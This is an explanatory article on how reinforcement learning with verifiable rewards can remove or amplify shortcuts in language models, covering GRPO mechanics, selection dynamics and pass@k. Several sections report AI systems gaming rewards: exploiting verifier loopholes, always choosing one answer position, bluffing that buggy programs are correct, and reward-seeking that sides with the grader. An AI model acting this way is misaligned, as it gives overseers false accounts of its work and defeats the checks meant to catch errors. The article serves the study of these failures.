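# Does reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards remove or amplify the shortcuts a language model learned in pretraining?

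## What is this training, and what counts as a shortcut?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models. It uses problems, usually from mathematics or programming, for which a computer program can tell whether an answer is correct. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program marks them right or wrong, and the training makes the right ones more probable. It is the main method behind reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Scores on mathematics benchmarks usually rise, but researchers disagree about what the rise means. Some of the habits a model has from its earlier training are shortcuts. For example, it may remember the answer to a published test problem, or favour one position in a list of options. RLVR could remove shortcuts, since they often lead to wrong answers, or strengthen them, since they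 sometimes lead to right ones and the program usually checks only the final answer.

Before reinforcement learning, a model goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal, but when given a question, it tends to continue the text instead of answering. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example answers, which often include a chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before a final answer.

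Developers do not always keep to that order. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "zero RL" for reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model, without SFT first. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. The model reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. For its successor, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first ran SFT on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then reinforcement learning, then a second round of SFT and a second round of reinforcement learning. Here, "base model" means the model before the reinforcement learning under study, so its habits usually come from pretraining but may come from SFT.

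### One step of the training

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models. Earlier methods scored answers with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a verifier, a program that decides whether an answer earns the reward. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the verifier extracted the last number in the model's text and compared it with the answer key. A match earned 10 points and anything else earned 0; most later work uses 1 and 0. For code, the verifier runs tests on the program the model wrote. Some verifiers are language models that compare an answer with a reference.

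The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, originally with a learned reward model. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question. The older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network about the same size as the model to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's average reward.

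Take one problem and eight rollouts, a rollout being one complete answer with its reasoning. Two are correct and earn 1, and six are wrong and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(2 × 6)/8, or about 0.433. Each rollout then receives an advantage, which says how far it did better or worse than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, r̄ is the group's mean reward and σ is its standard deviation. The two correct rollouts each get (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and the six wrong ones each get −0.58, so the eight advantages sum to zero. Rarer outcomes get advantages of larger magnitude, so if only one of the eight rollouts were correct, its advantage would be +2.65.

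Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. In a correct answer, the decisive line of algebra gets +1.73, and so do a false start the model later abandoned, a stock opening phrase and the formatting of the final answer.

The update then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with negative advantage, within limits. GRPO does this by maximising the following objective:

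$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t}\Big(L_{i,t} - \beta\, D_{KL}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{ref}]\Big)\right]$$

$$L_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}$$

The symbols are less forbidding than they look:

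- θ stands for the model's parameters, and π_θ for the model that is changing.
- π_θold is the frozen copy that wrote the rollouts.
- G is the number of rollouts in the group, eight in the example.
- q is the question, T_i is the length of rollout i in tokens, and o_i,t is its t-th token. The expression o_i,<t means all the tokens before that one.
- 𝔼 is an average over questions and over the rollouts sampled for them.
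- L_i,t is the contribution of one token: its advantage times the ratio ρ_i,t, or times the clipped ratio, whichever is smaller.
- ρ_i,t is the probability of a token now, divided by its probability when the model wrote it.
- ε sets how far that ratio may move before the push stops.
- D_KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference model π_ref, usually the model at the start, and β sets the price of drifting.

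*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives about 20% as the typical clipping limit, so ε = 0.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.50 when the model wrote it. In a correct rollout, raising that probability improves the objective only until it reaches 0.60. In a wrong rollout, lowering it improves the objective only until it reaches 0.40. Clipping also introduces a bias of its own, which matters when rewards are random. The updated model writes the next batch of rollouts, so whatever became more probable in one step appears more often in the next.

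*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question and set β to 0.04. Its 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

When the rollouts in a group all succeed or all fail, their rewards are identical, so the advantages are zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used recorded solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to estimate that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight. Verma describes a first run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the model never produced a passing attempt. RLVR works on what the model already writes at least occasionally, so the outcome depends heavily on what the base model contains, including its shortcuts.

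Bay and Yearick also proved a compact identity for right-or-wrong rewards. Leaving clipping and the drift penalty aside, the update for one question is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards (0.433 in the example) and s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average directions in parameter space that would make the correct and the wrong rollouts more probable. The update depends on how the correct rollouts differ from the wrong ones as a group. Nothing in it separates a feature that made the answers correct from a feature that happened to accompany them.

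### What makes something a shortcut

The term "shortcut" comes from work on image recognition. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network scores very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it does no better than guessing when the shapes appear elsewhere, because it learned the location and ignored the shape.

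Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by sorting the rules a model could learn according to which data they work on. Many rules do not fit the training data. Some fit it but fail on new examples of the same kind, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut also works on those new examples and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training data. The intended solution works on those data too. A high score on a test that resembles the training data therefore cannot rule out a shortcut, however large the test. Geirhos and colleagues concede that people can disagree about which solution is intended, though arithmetic leaves little room for dispute.

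In RLVR, a shortcut is a way of reaching rewarded answers through a surface feature or a memory, which fails when that feature changes. The clearest example is recalling a test answer. Benchmark problems are published online with their solutions, and those pages end up in pretraining data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, only the opening of a published competition problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model supplied the rest of the question word for word (the task is to count the n for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power), wrote out some reasoning and reached the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, made up a different question about divisors. Qwen's reasoning looks like any other chain of thought, so visible working does not show that the model solved the problem from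 scratch. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) calls such retrieval a "memorization shortcut" and hypothesizes that training on uninformative rewards activates it.

On multiple-choice questions, a model can choose an answer by its position instead of solving the problem. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a training set in which this shortcut always works. They turned 1,266 GSM8K problems into questions with four options and put the correct answer at A every time. This made the reward confounded, meaning that it was correct on every example but a shortcut, always choosing A, earned just as much as solving the problem.

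Sensitivity to wording is harder to explain, because an error that appears when the wording changes shows that the model depended on something in the original, but not what it was. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) gives examples from a Hindi version of GSM8K, where Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google model, reasoned correctly about a question but made an error when its parts were reordered. In one example, Clara has 20 books and the question is how many more she has than Alice. The model correctly works out that Alice has 16, then answers −4. Adding irrelevant details to a question can cause similar errors.

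Loopholes in the verifier differ from all of these because the flaw is in the marking, and the rewarded answer may be wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such errors. One audit they cover found a mathematics checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Language models acting as judges have approved a response consisting of a single colon. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors, which no model can learn to trigger, from systematic ones tied to some property of the response. A model can exploit a systematic error if its responses have that property often enough for training to reinforce it, and GRPO will then amplify whatever the verifier accepts.

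Answer format is a shortcut in the full sense only when it earns a model credit that its answer doesn't deserve. The answer extractor, the program that finds the final answer in a model's text, may look only inside a particular LaTeX box, so a model that learns to use the box scores higher. If its answers were already right, it has only learned a harmless convention.

Pretraining teaches a model sound methods as well as shortcuts, so a pretrained habit is not necessarily a shortcut. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing computer code that nobody runs. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of its answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90% under rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. The training strengthened a pretrained habit, but working through a calculation as a program is a method that need not fail when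 the numbers or names in a problem change. By contrast, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that correct rewards reduced the use of code in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, while format and random rewards made no significant difference. Counting how often a habit appears therefore cannot show whether training has removed or amplified a shortcut.

### How to tell removal from amplification

Researchers can check whether training removed or amplified a shortcut by changing the surface feature of a problem, but not the problem itself, and testing the model on it before and after training. The right change depends on the shortcut.

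| Shortcut | What to change | Sign that the model relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled test answer | Use problems newer than the model, or cut the question short | Accuracy drops on new problems; right answers appear for unfinished questions |
| Answer position | Shuffle the options | One letter dominates the choices |
| Wording or irrelevant detail | Reorder or rephrase the question, or add a detail that does not matter | Answers that were right turn wrong |
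| Verifier loophole | Mark the same answers with a stricter checker | Rewarded answers fail |
| Answer format | Read the same outputs with an extractor that accepts any clearly stated answer | Part of the gain disappears |

Training removes a shortcut if the base model fails when the feature changes but the trained model succeeds. It amplifies the shortcut if the trained model relies on the feature more than the base model did. Training can also create a shortcut from a feature the base model never relied on, which is a different finding from amplification.

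Mishra and colleagues trained the same models on the same questions twice, once with the correct answer always at A and once with the options shuffled, then tested both versions on 135 new questions with shuffled options. After the shuffled training, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 67% and chose A 33% of the time. After the training with A always correct, it scored 26%, about what guessing would give, and chose A 99% of the time. The high rate of choosing A suggests that the score fell because of the shortcut and not because the model had forgotten its arithmetic, a distinction that accuracy alone could not show. The models' written reasoning partly supports this. In between 19% and 66% of its test answers, depending on the method of measurement, Qwen2.5-3B reached the correct result in its working and then picked a wrong option, usually A. The bias emerged during the training and was not simply present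 in the models beforehand. All these models were open and had at most 14 billion parameters, and some of the larger ones resisted the shortcut.

When researchers can't measure a shortcut directly, as they can with the rate of choosing A, they have to compare accuracy on original and altered problems, and the result can be ambiguous. Suppose a base model solves 50% of the original problems and 40% of the reworded ones, and the trained model solves 80% and 60%. The gap has doubled from 10 points to 20, but the share of the score lost to rewording has grown only from a fifth to a quarter. The trained model is probably better at mathematics, since it also solves many more of the reworded problems. It may also depend somewhat more on familiar wording, so neither "removal" nor "amplification" fully describes the change.

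Sometimes training neither removes nor amplifies a shortcut, and only the score or the answer format changes. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives the example of a question about a runner's average speed. Qwen2.5-7B ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the version trained with RLVR puts the letter B in the LaTeX box. An extractor that reads only the box marks the first wrong and the second right. On 500 multiple-choice science questions, the measured gain from training is 30.6 points with this extractor, but 9.8 points on the same outputs with one that accepts a stated answer in either form. The other 20.8 points depend on the choice of extractor, so they are not evidence that training removed or amplified shortcuts.

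Training can also improve a model only by making correct answers that the base model could already produce more frequent. This is called sharpening, and researchers look for it with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Sharpening can occur whether training removes shortcuts or amplifies them, because the answers that become more frequent may come from a sound method or from a shortcut.

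## When does the training update favour a shortcut over a sound method?

Suppose a model sometimes answers a certain kind of question with a shortcut and sometimes with a sound method. RLVR reinforces whatever earned the reward, so the model should come to use the strategy that succeeds more often on the training questions more than it did before.

### Strategies competing for a share

Let w_i be the share of rollouts in which the model uses strategy i, and s_i the fraction of those rollouts that earn the reward. The average reward is s̄ = Σ w_i s_i. GRPO compares each rollout with its group's average, so, leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, a rollout that uses strategy i has an expected advantage of s_i − s̄. In the idealised case, each share grows or shrinks in proportion to its size and its advantage:

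$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = w_i\,(s_i - \bar{s})$$

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe competing types in a population. Dividing by w_i gives the growth rate of ln w_i. Subtracting the same expression for another strategy j removes the average:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j} = s_i - s_j \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \frac{w_i(t)}{w_j(t)} = \frac{w_i(0)}{w_j(0)}\,e^{(s_i-s_j)\,t}$$

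The time t measures the amount of training, roughly the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate.

Suppose a base model uses a shortcut 70% of the time and a sound method 30% of the time. If the shortcut succeeds on 60% of the training questions and the sound method on 90%, the sound method's odds grow by a factor of e³, or about 20, by t = 10, and its share rises from 30% to 90%. If the shortcut instead always earns the reward, as choosing A did in the confounded training set of Mishra and colleagues, the shortcut's odds grow by a factor of e over the same period, and its share rises from 70% to 86%.

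Average reward rises in both cases, from 69% to 87% in one and from 97% to almost 99% in the other, so a rising reward curve cannot show which strategy is gaining share. The starting shares affect only how long the change takes. A sound method that started at 1% would have reached just 17% by t = 10, but it would still be gaining. The direction depends on how often each strategy succeeds on the training questions, as marked by the verifier. A shortcut that fails on reworded questions is not penalised for this if the training set has none.

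*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a more general rule, the Price equation, which also comes from evolutionary biology and includes the replicator equation as the special case where the trait is "uses strategy i". Under this rule, an update changes the average of any trait of a model's answers by the covariance between that trait and the factor by which the update multiplies each answer's probability. A trait can therefore become more common without contributing to the reward, if rewarded answers tend to have it.

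They tested the rule on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint suggesting an answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model chose correctly. After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were right at least 50% of the time followed almost every wrong hint on test questions. Models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time showed almost no such effect. The comparison of success rates would explain this cutoff if the model's own calculations were initially right less than half the time. Soubki and colleagues point out that the Price equation describes past changes but does not forecast future ones, because the covariance shifts as the model changes.

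### What the drift penalty changes

If the success rates stay fixed, the best mixture under GRPO's drift penalty, weighted by β, maximises Σ w_i s_i − β Σ w_i ln(w_i/w_i⁰), where w_i⁰ is the base model's share. Setting the derivative to zero, with the shares constrained to sum to 1, gives

$$w_i^* = \frac{1}{Z}\,w_i^0\,e^{s_i/\beta}$$

where Z is the constant that makes the shares sum to 1. This is the mixture that the replicator equation reaches at t = 1/β, so the example above corresponds to β = 0.1. With the 0.04 used for *DeepSeekMath*, the sound method would end at 99.9% in the first case and the shortcut at 97% in the second. A small β hardly protects the base model's mixture, and it magnifies small differences in success.

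The formula multiplies base probabilities, so a strategy with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, but a strategy that never appears in the rollouts receives no reward, so it also tends to stay rare. The exception would be a new strategy that the model builds from skills it already has.

A similar formula holds for individual answers, with each answer's reward in place of the success rate. It raises the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor relative to the wrong ones. If training could adjust each answer separately, it would remove the wrong answers and leave the correct ones in their old proportions. In the first example, 42% of the base model's answers are correct ones from the shortcut and 27% are correct ones from the sound method, so the shortcut would still produce 61% of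 the answers after training, even though it was less reliable before training. Whether the sound method takes over therefore depends on whether the model learns to use the method in general or only to give particular correct answers.

### Do real models select strategies this way?

Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this kind of selection in four tasks: reaching a target number by addition and subtraction, evaluating long arithmetic expressions, solving hard number theory problems, and solving hard geometry problems. They sorted the models' answers into reasoning patterns, such as checking each step or checking only at the end, mostly using another language model, DeepSeek-V3. To measure a pattern's success rate, they gave a model the start of an answer that followed the pattern and recorded how often it finished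 correctly.

After RLVR, the models used the more successful patterns more often. In the target-number task, they mostly shifted from the fourth most successful pattern to the most successful one. The success rate within each pattern sometimes stayed nearly the same, most clearly in that task. This supports the view that, in at least some tasks, RLVR changes how often a model uses each pattern without changing how often the pattern succeeds. However, the patterns were styles of working, not known shortcuts, and Chen and colleagues say that the model-made categories need further validation. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2026 version of the study, adds that the training mainly changes a small set of critical tokens, which changes the mix of patterns.

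### How a better method can fall behind

The replicator equation describes an update called the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the model's output probabilities change. Ordinary gradient ascent measures it by how much the parameters change, which puts rare strategies at a disadvantage. If each strategy has its own adjustable score, gradient ascent changes that score in proportion to w_i(s_i − s̄), so the score of a rarely used strategy changes little, however good the strategy is. With two strategies, the better one still gains, but more slowly than under the replicator equation. In the first example, the sound method would reach 64% by t = 10 instead of 90%.

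With three strategies, training can temporarily reduce the use of the best one. Suppose a model uses a shortcut in 70% of its rollouts, a poor method in 25%, and a sound method in 5%, and that these succeed 60%, 20%, and 90% of the time. The average success rate is 51.5%. The push on each strategy is its share of rollouts times the difference between its success rate and the average. This is 0.70 × 0.085, or about 0.06, for the shortcut and 0.05 × 0.385, or about 0.02, for the sound method. The shortcut takes over most of the poor method's share, and the sound method's share falls slightly at first.

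Chen and colleagues call this period the entanglement stage. They proved that the best pattern eventually dominates, but their bound on the waiting time can grow faster than exponentially as that pattern becomes rarer in the base model. A training run may therefore end long before the sound method catches up with the shortcut. This delay doesn't occur if the base model's overall accuracy is already higher than the success rate of every pattern except the best. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of the best pattern can shorten the wait by making that pattern more common before reinforcement learning begins.

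Sampling makes matters worse for rare methods. The equations describe average changes, and Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi note, in work on multi-agent learning, that replicator dynamics often leave out the effects of chance. A strategy used in 0.1% of rollouts appears in fewer than 1 in 100 groups of eight, so its early progress depends on a few lucky samples. Clipping also limits how fast it can grow. With ε = 0.2, the token that opens a rare strategy would need about 34 batches to go from 0.1% to 50%, even if every batch raised its probability as far as clipping allows.

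Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right. A strategy that does well on those questions can therefore gain even if its overall success rate is slightly lower.

### Bluffing as a race

The mixture model also assumes that success rates stay fixed and that training on one question does not affect the others. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what happens when neither assumption holds. In one of their tasks, a model has to say whether a short program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and it earns r if a checker confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it earns b without any check. The model can therefore bluff by calling a buggy program correct, which always earns b. An honest attempt earns r only with probability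 p, the rate at which the model's counterexamples work.

Comparing expected rewards gives the same rule as before, with payoffs in place of success rates. Honesty should survive if pr is greater than b. The experiments covered seven combinations of task and starting model, using open models with roughly 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. No run with pr/b above 1 before training ended with the model mostly bluffing, though honesty also survived in some runs where the ratio was below 1.

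The clearest cases come from logic puzzles in which the model decides whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. The model bluffs when it says that the conclusion follows without giving a valid proof. Although one 3-billion-parameter model began about 99% honest on puzzles where the conclusion did not follow, it collapsed into bluffing in every run when an honest attempt earned 80% as much reward as a bluff on average. At 95%, honesty in all four runs fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The model's honest attempts had improved with practice, from 77% valid to about 86%, so they earned more reward than bluffing.

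Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between bluffs crowding out honest attempts and honest attempts getting better. As a control, they rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start but no extra reward for improvement. All nine control runs below the threshold collapsed, while five of the nine matching runs with a real checker survived. Chance decided some outcomes. At 93%, one of two runs survived, though the two had looked alike for the first 30 steps.

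Training on one kind of question also changed answers to the other kind. "Correct" is the right verdict for a correct program, but learning to give it there made the model more likely to give it for buggy programs too. An update therefore increases honesty only when

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

where p̃ is the success rate of honest attempts, weighted towards questions on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ is the relative strength of the pull from the other questions. This pull weakens as the model settles on the right verdict for those questions. Some runs with pr/b just above 1 therefore moved towards bluffing before they recovered.

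With pr/b at 1.25, a 3-billion-parameter coding model identified only 26% of buggy programs after 10 steps. When Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct programs from the training, it identified 92%, but by step 30 it classified every correct program as buggy. Raising the reward for honest attempts also led to false alarms. With pr/b at 3, the two coding models ended up classifying about half of all correct programs as buggy.

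Bottman and Oblomkov propose rewarding honest attempts generously at first and cutting that reward once the model has improved. On harder logic puzzles, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at the lower reward, while models trained at that reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%. These experiments used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that, for one of the models, including the division would have moved the threshold from pr = b to r = b, so the exact threshold depends on the algorithm.

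### Why varied training can favour general strategies

The effect of training on one question on the model's answers to others matters even more when training covers many kinds of task. Suppose a model trains equally on ten environments (types of task, each with its own reward). It has a general method that works in all ten and a separate trick for each. Every strategy succeeds 90% of the time where it applies, and the model's average success rate is 60%. At the start, the general method has an advantage of 0.3 in every environment. Each trick has the same advantage in only one environment, so its average over all training is 0.03. If what the model learns about the general method in one environment carries over to the others, that method grows ten times as fast as each trick.

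*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. The post *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of this effect, in which a general strategy can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough. A comment on the post makes explicit that this requires updates to transfer between environments, and adds that a strategy can also win by improving faster than its rivals.

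A general strategy can still be a shortcut. *Physics of RL* gives the example of reward-seeking, where a model reasons about what will be rewarded instead of simply doing the task. Varied training could weaken many narrow shortcuts while strengthening this broad one. Evidence on whether RLVR does this is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more with their grader, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect.

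## Do trained models solve problems that their base models cannot?

RLVR can reinforce a method only if the method appears in the model's rollouts. If training only selects among methods the base model already has, it can replace a shortcut only on problems where the base model also had a better method. Researchers disagree about whether training does more than this selection. They usually test this by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at the same problems and comparing which problems each solves at least once.

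### How pass@k works

If a model answers a particular problem correctly with probability p, its pass@k on that problem, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and the benchmark score is the average of this over all the problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. When k is in the hundreds, the score depends mostly on whether the model can reach a correct answer at all. A problem that it gets right only 2% of the time is almost certain to yield a success within 256 attempts.

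Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers sample n answers, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. The usual estimate, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its Codex model, is

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers drawn from the n that contain no correct answer. Suppose 2 of 10 answers are correct and k is 5. There are 252 ways to pick five answers, and 56 of them miss both correct ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting p = 2/10 into the first formula would give 67%. That simpler calculation is too low on average, while the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true value. When k equals n, each problem counts as 1 if any answer was correct and 0 otherwise, so a problem solved once in 256 attempts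 counts as much as one solved every time.

A trained model can score higher than its base model on pass@1 but lower on pass@k at larger k. For example, a benchmark might be half easy problems and half hard ones. The base model might solve each easy problem in 40% of attempts and each hard one in 2%, while the trained model solves each easy problem in 90% of attempts and each hard one in 0.2%.

| Attempts per problem (k) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 256 |
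|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21% | 47% | 57% | 86% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% | 51% | 56% | 70% |

The curves cross between k = 4 and k = 8. The trained model has become much more reliable on easy problems, but its correct answers to hard ones are now ten times rarer. With 4,096 attempts, it would still solve almost every hard problem. A crossing shows that some correct answers have become rarer, not that the model has lost the ability to produce them.

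### The base model catches up

Yue and colleagues found such crossings across many models and tasks. In mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 each with a version that other researchers had trained using GRPO. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American competition. They also tested code models on three programming benchmarks and a vision-language model on mathematics problems with pictures.

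The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level problems in mathematics and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the trained model's initial lead of nearly 30 points also disappeared with enough attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR only sharpened the base model's existing abilities.

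In their own training runs, most of the drop in pass@256 came after step 150. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. By step 150, pass@1 had risen from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 had fallen only from 69.1% to 68.3%. By step 450, pass@1 had gained just 3 more points, but pass@256 had fallen to 63.9%.

The base model did not always overtake the trained models when each had many attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and with 256 attempts per problem (k = 256), all six trained models solved slightly more of MATH500 than the base model did (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). Three of the six were also marginally ahead on the 821 olympiad-level problems. These differences amount to a handful of problems, so they don't show that training enabled the model to solve new ones,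 but they do show that a short training run doesn't necessarily reduce the number it can solve.

The lists of problems each model solved support the sharpening account more directly. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

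Yue and colleagues also asked whether the base model could plausibly have written the trained model's answers. They measured this with perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(Y\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here x is the problem, Y is an answer of T tokens, y_t is its t-th token, and P is the probability the base model gives that token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 1 means the base model predicted every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 2 means it was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The trained model's answers had low perplexities, similar to those of the base model's most predictable answers.

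This analysis covered only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model to each problem. Perplexity also averages over all the tokens in an answer, so an answer can have low perplexity under the base model and still contain a decisive step that the base model would almost never generate. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a one-in-a-million probability under the base model raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

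Training also makes a model's answers less varied, which reduces the benefit of extra attempts. Yue and colleagues tested whether this explained the crossing by raising the trained model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its choices are, until its output was about as varied as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so reduced variety was only part of the explanation.

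Distillation, in which a model learns by SFT from solutions written by a stronger model, gave a different result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above the original at every k that Yue and colleagues tested, which suggests that imitation can teach the smaller model methods it rarely or never uses by itself. They compared released models rather than matched training runs, so the teacher's solutions may not have been the only difference. They also left open whether models trained with RLVR at a larger scale would eventually overtake their base models. None of the models they tested had more than 32 billion parameters.

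### Could the base model be guessing?

A correct final answer may be a lucky guess, and lucky guesses become more likely as the number of attempts, k, grows. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts 23% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. A model that can rule out even a few wrong answers would do better. If the base model's answers are more varied than the trained model's, it will also make more distinct guesses, so guessing could raise its score at large k.

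Yue and colleagues tried to rule this out by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model gave at least one correct answer with sound reasoning on 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so on 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any working. They also set aside one ambiguous case for the base model, which then gave at least one correct answer with sound reasoning on 5 of its 6 hardest problems. The trained model did so on 4 of its 6.

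*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the objection with a metric called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the chain of thought and the final answer are correct. The estimator stays the same, but c becomes the number of answers that pass both tests. Another language model judged the reasoning. On AIME problems, the trained model kept its lead over the base model as the number of attempts grew, whereas the base model had been catching up under ordinary pass@k.

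The two results are compatible, because the base model can have a sound solution to most of the problems it solves even if some of its lead at large k comes from guesses. Neither check is conclusive, since the hand check covered only a few dozen problems and the judge in the other study could make mistakes. But Yue and colleagues found the same crossing on code, where guessing cannot easily explain it because an answer has to pass a whole set of tests.

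### Losses from training on solved problems

Even if the crossing is real, RLVR may still teach a model something new. A model could learn to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve others, and comparing pass@256 scores would show only the net change. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Suqin Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens.

Their argument starts from how much pass@k improves when the success rate on one problem rises slightly. The derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^k is

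$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With k = 256, the derivative of pass@k with respect to p is 256 when p is zero but only about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is 1/8. Once a model succeeds in one of eight attempts at a problem, its pass@256 is already almost exactly 1, and more training on that problem can hardly raise it. Standard RLVR nevertheless spends most of its updates on such problems. Those updates make the model more reliable, but they also concentrate its answers on a few solutions, and this can reduce variety on other problems where the model needs varied attempts.

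Suqin Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. After epoch 5, the success rate on the training problems kept rising, from 69% to 77%, but accuracy on separate MATH problems stayed at about 72%. Between epochs 5 and 20, the model's average success rate in a single attempt (pass@1) on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the average share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

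They then followed individual problems from three benchmarks. The base model had failed 265 of them in all 256 attempts. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of these at least once, but by epoch 20 it solved only 38. By then it also no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

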